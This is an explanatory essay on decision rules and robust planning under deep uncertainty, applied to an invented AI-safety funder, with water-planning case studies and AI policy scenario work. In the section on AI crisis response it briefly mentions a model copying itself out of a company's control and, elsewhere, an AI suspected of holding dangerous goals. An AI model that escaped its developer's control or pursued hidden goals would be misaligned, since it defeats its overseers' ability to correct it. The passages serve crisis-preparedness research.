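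A defender can add that the board learns something from a new option. Once the crash programme exists, the foundation could do more about the early future than it thought, so it loses more by neglecting that future. This explains why capacity and the projects both look worse in the early future than they did before, but not why the board should now switch from the projects to capacity, giving up 3 points in the middle future and 4 in the late one to gain a single point in the early one.

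Minimax regret does obey a weaker condition. A new option can't change the order of the existing ones unless it is better than all of them in at least one future. Adding a poorer copy of an existing grant therefore has no effect, which rules out the crudest ways of rigging the list. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition to derive a version of the rule for people who learn as they go. If someone's choice between two options depends on what else is available, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this as a sign that they regard the odds as unclear. That may well describe how people behave, but it doesn't show that they are wise to choose this way.

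### What each rule gives up

A better defence of minimax regret is that every rule breaks some condition that sounds reasonable. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the rules in this way for RAND, by listing conditions and working out which rule satisfies which. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a version of his results that starts from six conditions:

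- The rule ranks all the options on a list, without circles.
- The names of the options and futures make no difference.
- An option that pays more in every future ranks higher.
- A ranking that holds all the way as payoffs approach some value also holds at that value.
- If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.
- Splitting one future into two with identical payoffs changes nothing.

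Maximin and minimax regret meet all six. They differ in whether they meet Chernoff's condition or another one, called *independence*, which concerns risks that the choice can't affect.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the board's choice takes effect. If it lands tails, the money goes instead to a fixed scheme that pays 8 in the early future and nothing in the others. The choice matters only on heads, so it would be odd if the toss changed the board's ranking. Under maximin, the ranking does change. Averaged over the coin toss, capacity now pays 6, 2 and 2, while the projects pay 5.5, 3.5 and 4, so the projects have the better worst case. Minimax regret still gives the same ranking, because the tails payoff in each future is the same for every option and so every regret halves.

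Puppe and Schlag assume the six conditions and some overlap between the payoffs possible in different futures. They prove that maximin is then the only rule that meets Chernoff's condition and a weak form of independence, and that minimax regret is the only rule that meets full independence and the weaker condition on new options. Therefore, no rule can meet the six conditions, Chernoff's condition and full independence together.

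Expected value meets Chernoff's condition and full independence, so it must break one of the six. If the probabilities are unequal, the choice can depend on which future has which name. Equal probabilities avoid that problem, but the choice can then depend on whether a future is split in two. At one third each, foundations have the highest expected value, about 6.7. The staff might then split the early future into versions with and without a government project, with the same payoffs in both. Four equal weights would give urgent work 6.75 and foundations 5.25, so the board would change its decision only because one future was described in more detail.

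A board can use proofs from axioms to see what a decision rule commits it to, but it still has to choose the rule itself. Savage's theorem, that a consistent person must act as if they had probabilities, seems to favour expected value. But *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* notes that the original proof needs an infinite set of futures, which doesn't suit planners with a short list. It also reports that Stoye has eight axioms which together imply minimax regret.

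### The worst future on the list

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". To illustrate, suppose the staff add a fourth future in which transformative AI arrives in late 2027, before most of the grants have produced anything. Urgent work is worth half a point in that future, and everything else is worth nothing. The maximin choice then switches from capacity to urgent work because of that half point. The other three futures no longer affect the result, even though the choice matters far more in them. If urgent work were also worth nothing in 2027, all four options would tie and maximin would give no guidance.

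AI risk planners can nearly always think of a future in which no grant would help, so the board's decision under maximin could depend entirely on whether somebody mentions one. Minimax regret avoids this problem. In the 2027 future, no option can fall more than half a point short of the best one, so adding that future doesn't change the largest regrets.

Puppe and Schlag show that a rule that ignores the bad futures and applies maximin to the good ones also satisfies all of Milnor's conditions if every possible payoff in the bad futures is lower than every possible payoff in the good ones. If nothing the foundation could fund would ever be worth more than half a point in 2027, the board could leave that future out without breaking any of the conditions. But the board would have to be confident that nobody could design a grant that did well in 2027.

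The list of futures may also omit something important. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual future for everything the planners left out, and multiplies the regret in each future by that future's degree of membership in the list. In the choice between the projects and capacity alone, if the three named futures each have a membership of 1, the largest regret is 1 for the projects and 4 for capacity. If capacity might beat the projects by up to 6 points in a residual future with membership $\mu$, or fall short by up to 2, the largest regret becomes the larger of 1 and $6\mu$ for the projects, and the larger of 4 and $2\mu$ for capacity. Capacity is then the better choice when $\mu$ exceeds two thirds.

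The calculation quantifies a common intuition that trained people are useful when something unexpected happens. But the foundation would have to guess both the membership and the limits of 6 and 2, and it is hard to see what evidence would help.

### When good enough is good enough

RAND's researchers recommend robust satisficing more often than any other rule for deep uncertainty, but philosophers have mostly ignored it. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) is an exception. They think the main attraction of robustness is that the best policy on someone's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Urgent work is a mild example. Its expected value is 6.9 on the early-leaning member's probabilities but 4.8 on her colleague's, while the projects score 5.2 and 6.6.

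The main worry about choosing the option that reaches the floor in the most futures is that this rule may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. To say that an option does well in more futures, a planner has to count or weigh the futures, and giving each the same weight is the same as giving each the same probability. The share of futures in which an option reaches the floor is then the expected value of a payoff that equals 1 when the option reaches the floor and 0 when it doesn't.

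In the foundation's table, with a floor of 5, urgent work, foundations and the projects each pass in two of the three futures. If the staff split the early future in two, urgent work passes in three of the four and wins. Requiring an option to pass in every future removes the need to count futures, but then the rule behaves like maximin with some tolerance, and no option would pass in the 2027 future.

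Mogensen and Thorstad consider a version that may escape the objection because it counts probability assignments instead of futures. The planner gathers every assignment consistent with the evidence and works out the share of them under which an option's expected value is good enough. Savage argues against this version too. If each assignment is weighted by the chance that it is right, the planner can average the assignments and get a single probability for every future, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

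The reply is that no member of the committee needs to be right. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, hold that vague evidence calls for vague opinions, and that the whole committee represents the correct state of mind. The weights then measure only how large each group of members is, not whether it is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. They point out that planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct set to be known. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly. Exactly one of those futures will happen, so the objection applies in full to the foundation's simple count.

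A planner could count how often each option is best, so settling for good enough needs a justification. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, was thinking of a searcher who examines options one by one and saves effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. The foundation already has all its options in view, so Simon's reason doesn't apply. The philosopher Michael Slote makes the much more controversial claim that choosing less than the best can be reasonable even when the best requires no extra sacrifice. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a more modest reading, in which robust satisficing is a test that an acceptable option has to pass. The planner could then use other grounds to choose among the options that pass, for example by dropping any that another option dominates.

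One argument for counting how often an option is good enough, rather than how often it is best, comes from voting theory. Counting how often an option is best resembles *plurality voting*, where each committee member names one favourite, while counting how often it is good enough resembles *approval voting*, where each member may name several. Plurality voting can split the vote between similar options. Suppose 60% of a committee prefers a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefers taxes alone. The mixture wins if it appears on the ballot once, but if the ballot lists two versions and its supporters divide evenly, taxes alone win with 40% against 30% and 30%. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions. This matters in planning because a policy can be divided into any number of versions.

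The two methods give very different results for the foundation, especially for the projects, which are seldom the best option but usually acceptable. If we consider every possible way of assigning probabilities to its three futures and weight each assignment equally, foundations have the highest expected value on 59% of assignments, urgent work on 38%, the projects on 3% and capacity on none. If we instead approve every option with an expected value of at least 5, the projects are approved on 80% of assignments, foundations on 76%, urgent work on 63% and capacity on none.

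The floor matters as much as the voting method. With a floor of 4, capacity wins with 100%, but with a floor of 6, foundations win with 62%, against 55% for the projects. Anyone who can set the floor can therefore more or less choose the winner, and voting theory has no rule for where to set it.

The argument about split votes also counts against RAND's usual version of the rule, which treats an option as good enough if its regret is small. (Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small it should be.) If the board accepts any option with a regret of 8 or less in every future, capacity and the projects pass. If the crash programme is added to the options, only capacity passes, though capacity and the projects both still meet a fixed floor of 3. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and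 Thorstad give much more weight to keeping irrelevant options from changing the result.

They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If runaway warming were about to make the planet uninhabitable and it was too late to prevent it, every option would have zero regret, but people would still call it a catastrophe. The invented foundation's worst outcomes are also bad in absolute terms. But no choice of grants could help in the warming example, so it is more relevant to describing outcomes than to choosing between options.

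Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion. They think the strongest obstacle to robust satisficing is that approval voting may be better than plurality voting but still worse than some other method that needs no floor.

### How often the rules disagree in practice

It is easy to construct a table of three futures in which two measures of robustness rank plans differently. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) examined how often such disagreements occur in planning models with many more futures. They tested 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in 28 futures, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river, in 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the plans in the same order.

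| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Equal-weight average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Equal-weight average and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Agreement is high nearly everywhere except in Adelaide, where maximin differs from the other rules. Many of the Adelaide plans failed to meet demand in any year of their worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal. McPhail and colleagues count a pair of plans as stable only if both measures rank it the same way, so a pair that ties under only one measure lowers the figure. The 46% therefore reflects ties under maximin at least as much as any contradiction between the rules. The 2027 future caused the same problem for the foundation.

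Less familiar measures can disagree sharply. One of them adds up how far a plan falls below its own median performance in the worse half of the futures. It agreed with minimax regret on 97% of pairs for flooding at Lake Como but on only 6% for irrigation at the same lake. The pairwise comparison covers ten measures but not the satisficing one, so the foundation can't use it to judge how robust satisficing would compare.

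McPhail and colleagues explain that measures tend to agree when they process the payoffs in similar ways, and also when one plan beats another in most futures, since any sensible measure will then rank it higher. For the foundation, by contrast, the rules disagree a lot because urgent work is best in the early future and foundations are best in the late one. Maximin and minimax regret put four of the six pairs of options in the same order, while maximin and the equal-weight average do so for only one. A funder comparing variants of a single kind of grant would probably see results closer to Lake Como's.

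Earlier comparisons that McPhail and colleagues review also reach different conclusions. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that expected value, a precautionary rule and a regret-based rule gave similar results. In 2015 Herman and colleagues found that the choice of measure could significantly change the decision, although their two regret measures tended to agree. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt applied five measures to policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. They advise analysts to use several measures, and they found it especially useful to report an option's average performance separately from its spread. Following this advice takes little extra work, since most of the effort goes into working out the payoffs.

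### What speaks for each rule

Expected value is hard to beat when planners have credible probabilities and make many similar decisions, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Using it also makes people state where they disagree. The foundation's two members can see that they disagree about dates but agree about what the grants are worth. They could average their probabilities, which would give expected values of 6.4 for foundations, 5.9 for the projects and 5.85 for urgent work. But the early-leaning member would then be funding the option she ranks third, based on probabilities she doesn't believe.

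Maximin suits a decision where the worst result is intolerable and the options differ in how well they prevent it. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city running out of water. Maximin is a poor fit for the foundation because the board would give up a great deal to get capacity's guaranteed payoff of 4. No set of probabilities gives capacity the highest expected value. If payoffs scale with money, splitting the budget equally between urgent work and projects would yield 6.5, 6 and 5 in the three futures, which is better than capacity in each.

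Minimax regret is attractive when overspending and underspending are both serious mistakes, as when a city is considering an expensive desalination plant that it may not need. It works best if the planners can't easily add options, for instance because they are choosing among sealed bids, and if they trust their estimates of how large the payoffs are. The foundation can easily add options, and it doesn't trust its estimates of how large the payoffs are.

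Robust satisficing makes most sense when an external requirement sets the floor. For example, a water utility has to meet demand, and a restoration project has to stay within its budget. The foundation's floor of 3 isn't based on any such requirement. It would be easier to defend if it represented a definite result, such as producing at least one method that a developer could use before transformative AI arrived.

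The foundation's case falls between known odds and complete ignorance, because its members have probabilities but disagree on them. It can apply the cautious rules to the members' expected values instead of the raw payoffs. The projects then have the best worst case, with a lower score of 5.2, against 5.0 for foundations and 4.8 for urgent work. They also have the smallest maximum regret, at 1.7. That is how far they fall short of the early-leaning member's favourite, and they fall short of the late-leaning member's by 1.2. Foundations fall short by 1.9 for the early-leaning member, and urgent work by 3.0 for the late-leaning member.

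This is a better argument for the projects than the original regret calculation, because it still holds when the crash programme, which neither member ranks first, is included. But it still depends on who sits on the board. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules based on the worst expected value give the most extreme views too much power. A third member who put 0.8 on the early future and 0.1 on each of the others would change the choice to urgent work under both calculations. The board would have to decide whether 0.8 is a reasonable probability before either calculation could help it.

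## Stress-testing a plan across many futures

A decision rule covers only the options and futures listed in the table. The invented foundation's three futures leave out many combinations, such as AI arriving in 2034 while companies ignore outside research. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which grew out of RAND's computer experiments of the 1990s, tests a plan in hundreds or thousands of such combinations to find where it fails while there is still time to change it.

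### The procedure

An RDM analysis runs in a loop:

1. The planners propose one or more strategies, often starting with the plan they already have.
2. They list the uncertain factors, give each a range, and draw many combinations of values. Each combination is one future.
3. A computer model works out how every strategy would do in every future.
4. The planners mark the failures by a standard they chose beforehand. It can be absolute, such as running short of water, or relative, such as a large regret.
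5. They search for the few conditions that best describe the failures.
6. They revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, and check what the revision costs in the other futures.
7. They test the new strategy, add futures that might break it, and repeat until they are willing to settle.

Trying every combination is rarely possible. Ten factors with five values each already give almost ten million futures, so analysts usually draw a sample. A common method is *Latin hypercube sampling*. For 1,000 runs, it cuts the range of each factor into 1,000 equal slices and uses each slice once. The sample covers each factor evenly, though it still misses most combinations.

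The order of the steps matters when people disagree about the odds. RAND warns that analyses that start from a prediction tend to end in gridlock, because the parties argue about the projection, or in overconfidence, because they adopt a plan that works only if the projection is right. In RDM, people debate the odds late in the process, and only for the conditions that would make a plan fail.

### What the failures have in common

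The search in step 5 is called *scenario discovery*. As an example, suppose the foundation's staff build a tiny model of the three-to-five-year projects, with invented numbers. The model has two uncertain factors. The first is when transformative AI arrives, which ranges from January 2029 to January 2049. The second is when a developer first uses a result from the projects, which ranges from three to nine years after January 2027, depending on how long the research takes and how quickly developers adopt it. The plan fails if transformative AI arrives before a developer uses a result. The staff draw 1,000 combinations of the two factors, spread evenly over both ranges, and the plan fails in 200 of them.

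A list of 200 failures is not much use to a board. The staff want a *box*, meaning a range for one or more factors that picks out most of the failures and little else. They try "AI arrives before August 2032". This box holds 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two scores measure how good it is. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and *density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures:

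$$\text{coverage} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{150}{180} \approx 83\%$$

Outside the box, the plan fails in 50 of 820 runs, or about 6%. In those runs, AI arrives later but the results take even longer. In the 30 successes inside the box, AI arrives early but a developer adopts something even sooner.

Moving the date improves one score at the expense of the other:

| AI arrives before | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
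|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| August 2032 | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| January 2036 | 350 | 200 | 100% | 57% |

Anyone could find these boxes by looking at a graph of two factors, but with thirty factors analysts need an algorithm. The usual one is the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM). *REDS* (2019), a computer science paper that tries to improve on PRIM, treats it as the state of the art. PRIM starts with a box around all the runs, which here has 100% coverage and 20% density. It then tests cutting a thin slice, say 5% of the remaining runs, off the top or bottom of each factor's range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest density. In the foundation's model, it would first cut the latest arrival dates. Those 50 runs contain no failures, so density rises to 200 out of 950, or 21%. PRIM repeats this step, and after 33 or 34 cuts about 180 runs are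 left.

The method is called "patient" because it removes only a small share of the runs at a time. If it removed half of them at once, one bad cut could throw away a large group of failures. The analysts get the whole sequence of boxes and choose where to stop.

Analysts also have to weigh how easy a box is to understand. After a while, PRIM would start cutting the runs with the quickest results as well as those in which AI arrives latest. One such box contains the runs in which AI arrives before late April 2033 and the results take more than four years. It also holds 180 runs, but about 158 are failures, so coverage rises to 79% and density to 88%. A board might reasonably decide that a few percentage points aren't worth a second condition. Ease of understanding is also why analysts often prefer PRIM to its main rival, CART, which splits the runs with a branching series of yes-or-no questions.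 According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often scores better on coverage and density, but it frequently needs far too many separate regions to do so.

Boxes are also imprecise because they limit each factor separately. The real border between success and failure in this model is a slope, since a later arrival date allows more time for adoption. If the staff replaced the two factors with a single one, the arrival date minus the date of first use, then "below zero" would score 100% on both measures. This combined factor is obvious here because it defines failure. In larger models, researchers can look for combined factors with a statistical technique called principal component analysis.

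The staff can also use the box to revise the plan. The foundation can't delay AI, but it could require each project to deliver something usable partway through, and pay for engineers to help developers adopt it. If that shortened the wait for a first result from 3–9 years to 2–6 years, failures would fall from 200 to about 100. But the model counts any result that a developer uses as a success, so the staff would still have to judge whether the early results were good enough to matter.

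### A water plan in Southern California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan to meet growing demand as towns replaced local farmland. The agency intended to raise groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 a team from RAND helped the agency reassess it.

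The team built a model of the region's water system and used it to test the plan in 200 futures up to 2030. The uncertain factors included the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, and the agency's ability to meet its recycling and groundwater targets. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the best estimate in the original plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

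A combination of three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the share of it that seeped into the region's aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If even one of these did not happen, the plan should still do reasonably well. The managers learned much more from this than from a general warning about climate change, because they could track all three conditions.

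The team then compared the plan with six alternatives. Some had a fixed schedule of investments. Others were adaptive, meaning the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large.

| Plan | Futures with high costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan as written | About 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly checks and corrections | About 30 |
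| The same, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water at the start | 25 |

The agency chose the plan in the last row. A version that made every available improvement at the start would have eliminated nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest to carry out. The team ranked the plans by difficulty because it had no better data on costs, so the comparison shows what each plan protects against more clearly than what it would cost.

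The checks removed about 90 failures, and the extra recycling and storage removed about five more. That result depends on managers seeing the gap and acting on it at the next check, as they do in the model. Real managers may put off an expensive decision, in which case the plan would fail in more than 25 futures.

RAND reports that the exercise helped the agency build support for the plan, even among customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see which conditions would make the plan fail, but RAND is reporting on its own project.

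Some stress tests show that every option on the list is inadequate. In a 2012 study, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested ways of managing the Colorado River in 23,508 futures. They compared four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In many futures, none of the packages did well enough. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom estimated that if there was about a 30% chance of severely declining river flows, the region would probably need more drastic measures, such as water markets and new technologies. An AI funder might similarly learn that in some futures no division of its grants would help much, and that it should look for a different kind of action.

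### Attempts to bring this to AI

Researchers have proposed exploratory modelling for AI safety more often than they have done it. The most direct proposal, from 2026, is for an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy groups. Each group could adapt the model, test its strategy, use PRIM to isolate the futures in which the strategy fails, and prepare responses to them. The main example is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might blockade the island or invade it, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips and offered visas to Taiwanese engineers. A handful of written scenarios can't cover all these combinations. The author knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance, and the proposal contains only a plan for the model. The author also acknowledges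 two serious problems: policy groups may not have the staff to use the tool, and if they all used versions of the same model, they might all make the same mistake.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, focuses on crisis response. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about what happens when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself any further, and it isn't clear who would do what. Mengesha cites RDM as an alternative to planning on forecasts and proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and agencies would each file their planned responses. Reviewers could then look for gaps. Mengesha runs no simulation, so it remains unknown which scenarios would expose the largest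 gaps.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM as one way to choose among emergency capabilities, because any broad set of AI scenarios will suggest far more of them than a government can afford. The paper would give priority to capabilities that are useful in many futures and those that offer cheap protection against the worst ones.

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) applies this method to a different subject, simulating how scientists and the public respond as AI enters research funding. Its 5,000 runs, each up to 20,000 time steps long, used Latin hypercube sampling to vary 35 parameters and two starting conditions. The runs tested whether patterns from a few chosen scenarios held across the whole model. They show that a model of institutions adopting AI can be run on this scale, but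 they aren't evidence about any plan for frontier AI safety.

Other groups have people do the testing. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises at RAND with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. Participants had to respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises exposed missing capabilities and difficult decisions. But all ten used the same scenario, so they are less useful for testing a plan across many futures than for comparing how different people respond to one.

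#### Testing a policy by writing a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, recommends that anyone proposing a policy test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If the story works only because a rival government fails to take an obvious opportunity, the proposal is probably flawed.

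The group's best evidence comes from a mistake it made in a story where the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. While writing it, the forecasters realised that a sturdy agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme at an earlier point in the story to develop it, and they changed their views on which policies to pursue now.

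They apply the same test to a law making AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company suspects that its AI has dangerous goals, but a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability hardly affects its decision whether to continue. The forecasters accept that such a law could still help in other futures, or as a small part of a larger package.

One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so planners shouldn't assume that they follow their interests. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses equilibrium only as a sanity check. A plan is weaker if it needs a major actor to go against its own incentives, but the planner can still argue that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every story rests on an unstated assumption about who has the authority to pause development or enforce a rule. That seems right, and a planner could add who holds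 that authority to the list of uncertain factors.

A successful story shows that a policy works in at least one plausible future, whereas RDM is used to find the futures in which it doesn't. The forecasters call a good story a minimum standard, and they warn that writers can become too attached to one future or feel surer of a view because they have written it down in detail. Their remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points. They have since published a full policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a way to delay superintelligence. According to a podcast description from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

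The AI Futures Project has a quantitative model, but uses it to forecast dates. Nobody in these efforts has run a frontier AI safety plan through a large sample of futures and reported where it fails.

### Objections and replies

#### Nobody has a trusted model of AI development

Sceptics at RAND raised a version of this objection in 1982. A British task force was sailing for the Falkland Islands after Argentina had invaded, and everyone knew which forces the two sides had. The sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered how a model could give useful insight if nobody could trust its predictions.

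In 1993, Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. A *consolidative* model gathers the known facts into a substitute for the real system, so its users have to validate it first. An *exploratory* model is used to work out what would follow from many different assumptions, without treating any of them as correct. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) defends simulation in AI governance on similar grounds, arguing that these models are valuable because they reveal unintended consequences and the ways people adapt to a rule. If a model shows companies moving their training abroad to avoid a regulation, officials can check whether that is feasible without believing any of the model's numbers.

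An exploratory model proved useful in a dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack, which nobody could predict. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office assumed it would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 factors, varying this payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. The size of the payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. The guarantee saved money under almost any assumption except the one the two agencies had made, and Congress renewed it.

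This reply is only partly convincing for AI. In the insurance case, people disagreed about the inputs but mostly agreed on how to calculate the cost from them. Water models also have to obey physical laws. With AI, people disagree about the relationships themselves. A modeller can vary the numbers in Shah and colleagues' simple equation for automated research, but that doesn't correct for anything the equation leaves out.

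Historical data can rule out some bad models. In a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and kept only futures that matched economic growth and energy use over the previous fifty years. The 1,611 remaining futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in their projected emissions for the middle of this century. AI modellers have a much shorter record to match, and none of it covers a world in which AI does most AI research. They can run several rival models and see which failures appear in all of them, but this would not catch an error that all the models share.

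#### The ranges act as hidden probabilities

The foundation's plan failed in 20% of runs because the staff let AI arrive at any time up to 2049. If they had extended the range to 2069, it would have failed in 10%, even though the plan and the world would have been the same. Anyone who reads 20% as the chance of failure is assuming a probability distribution that nobody argued for. Likewise, the water plan's 120 failures out of 200 do not mean a 60% chance of high costs. Robust satisficing has this problem with counting futures, and more computing power does not solve it.

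Practitioners reply that the useful result is the description of the failures, and that the count is only a means to it. The toy model partly supports them. Extending the range to 2069 adds only successes, all outside the box, so "AI arrives before August 2032" keeps a coverage of about 75% and a density of about 83%. But density would rise if the staff drew more runs with slow adoption, so the scores also depend partly on hidden weights.

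Planners can also bring the probabilities into the open at the end. RAND suggests asking what someone would have to believe in order to choose option B over option A. Take urgent work and the three-to-five-year projects from the foundation's invented table of payoffs. Let the early future have probability $p$, and divide the rest equally between the other two. Urgent work is better when

$$10p + 3.5(1-p) > 3p + 7.5(1-p),$$

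which means when $p$ is above about 36%. One board member puts the early future at 50% and the other at 20%, so they still disagree. But now they know that the choice between these two options turns on one number, and that it would take a large change of mind for either of them to switch.

#### The numbers look more exact than they are

The foundation's 83% density depends on a failure standard that somebody chose and two ranges that somebody guessed. The water agency's 20% cost limit was also a choice. A sensible check is to change the standard and repeat the search. If the agency found the same three conditions with a limit of 15% or 25%, it could rely on them while ignoring the exact counts.

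Another check is to have a computer search for futures that contradict the conclusion. Robalino and Lempert had found that a combination of taxes and subsidies usually did better than taxes alone, but they had looked closely at only a few of their 30 inputs. They used an algorithm to search the rest for counter-examples. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones. This is stronger evidence than a single run of the analysis, although the search could only find problems that the model could represent.

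Mengesha acknowledges a similar danger in the proposed registry. Its library of scenarios could leave out the important cases, and organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. The danger is probably greater with a computer model, because a chart of 10,000 runs looks thorough even if every run leaves out the same thing.

### A version for one day, without code

Building the model is often too expensive for a small organisation, but a team of about five can go through the same loop with index cards, using its own judgement instead of the simulation. The team mainly loses the ability to handle many factors at once.

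The team first writes down the plan and a definition of failure, before considering any futures. It then picks a few uncertain factors and gives each two or three values. Sarma and colleagues recommend using published forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around, so the team can take early, middle and late dates from rival forecasts.

The foundation's staff might vary the arrival date (2029, 2034 or 2045), whether companies work with outside researchers, whether governments require safety tests, and whether training methods resemble today's. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, one per card. At seven minutes per card, the exercise takes just under three hours. Each person should write "pass" or "fail" before the discussion starts, because otherwise everyone tends to adopt the most senior person's opinion. The team should set aside the cards it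 can't agree on, since a disagreement may reveal an unstated assumption.

Suppose the staff judge that the three-to-five-year projects fail on all eight cards with AI in 2029, because no project has finished. They also judge that the projects fail whenever companies shut out outside researchers and governments require no tests, because nobody then has a reason to use the results. That adds four failures among the later dates, making 12 in all. The team sorts the failed cards into piles and works out the scores by counting:

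| Condition | Cards | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 2029 | 8 | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| Companies shut out outsiders and governments require no tests | 6 | 6 | 50% | 100% |

The coverage figures add up to more than 100% because two cards meet both conditions. The staff already knew about the problem with early AI. The other condition is more useful to them because it doesn't depend on dates and they can act on it. They might require each project to have a partner inside an AI company before funding it.

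In the afternoon the team revises the plan and judges all the cards again, including the ones that passed, because a fix can cause new failures. For instance, a project with a company partner may collapse if the company does, which could matter a great deal by 2045.

The revised plan is also worth testing on futures that the team didn't write. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, has five scenarios built from six major uncertainties. They leave out any intervention by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies. Someone can also write a page on how the worst remaining failure would unfold, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and ask at each step what the other actors would do. If the team has more time, it can play out that future as a group. Girven, an organiser of RAND's exercises, describes a two-hour format.

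Twenty-four cards are too few to find complicated patterns. Each combination of three yes-or-no conditions appears on only three cards, so a single doubtful judgement could create or hide a pattern. The water agency's problem was a combination of this kind, and its managers might well have missed it with cards. A team that suspects such an interaction has good reason to build a small model, and a spreadsheet may be enough.

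## Weighting futures by how much can be changed in them

A stress test can show the invented foundation which futures its plan fails in, but those futures don't all deserve the same effort. If no grant could help in one of them, money aimed at it achieves nothing, however likely or terrible that future is. The *leverage* of a future is how much good a given amount of effort would do if that future came about. A future's claim on effort is its probability $p$ multiplied by its leverage $\ell$:

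$$\text{claim}(s) = p(s) \times \ell(s)$$

Suppose one future has a probability of 60% and another has 20%, but a grant would do four times as much good in the less likely one. The less likely future then gets more weight, because its probability times the benefit is 0.8 (0.2 × 4), compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for the other.

The foundation's payoff table already reflects some leverage, since urgent work scores 10 in the early future and 2 in the late one. Multiplying those scores by a separate leverage figure would count it twice. A separate figure is useful earlier, when people are deciding which future to design their work for. In AI safety, they mostly disagree about whether to aim at short timelines (futures in which powerful AI arrives within a few years) or long ones.

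### One calculation with two answers

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave an early formal version of the problem. He compared safety work for AI that reaches roughly human level within twenty years with safety work for AI that takes twenty to seventy years to get there. The first period ran to 2035, which would include both the foundation's early and middle futures.

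He assumed that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to $1/x$, where $x$ is all the work the problem will receive before the solution is due. If a problem attracts ten times as many researchers, each extra one makes a tenth of the difference. The value $v$ of extra work on the soon problem ($S$), compared with the later one ($L$), is

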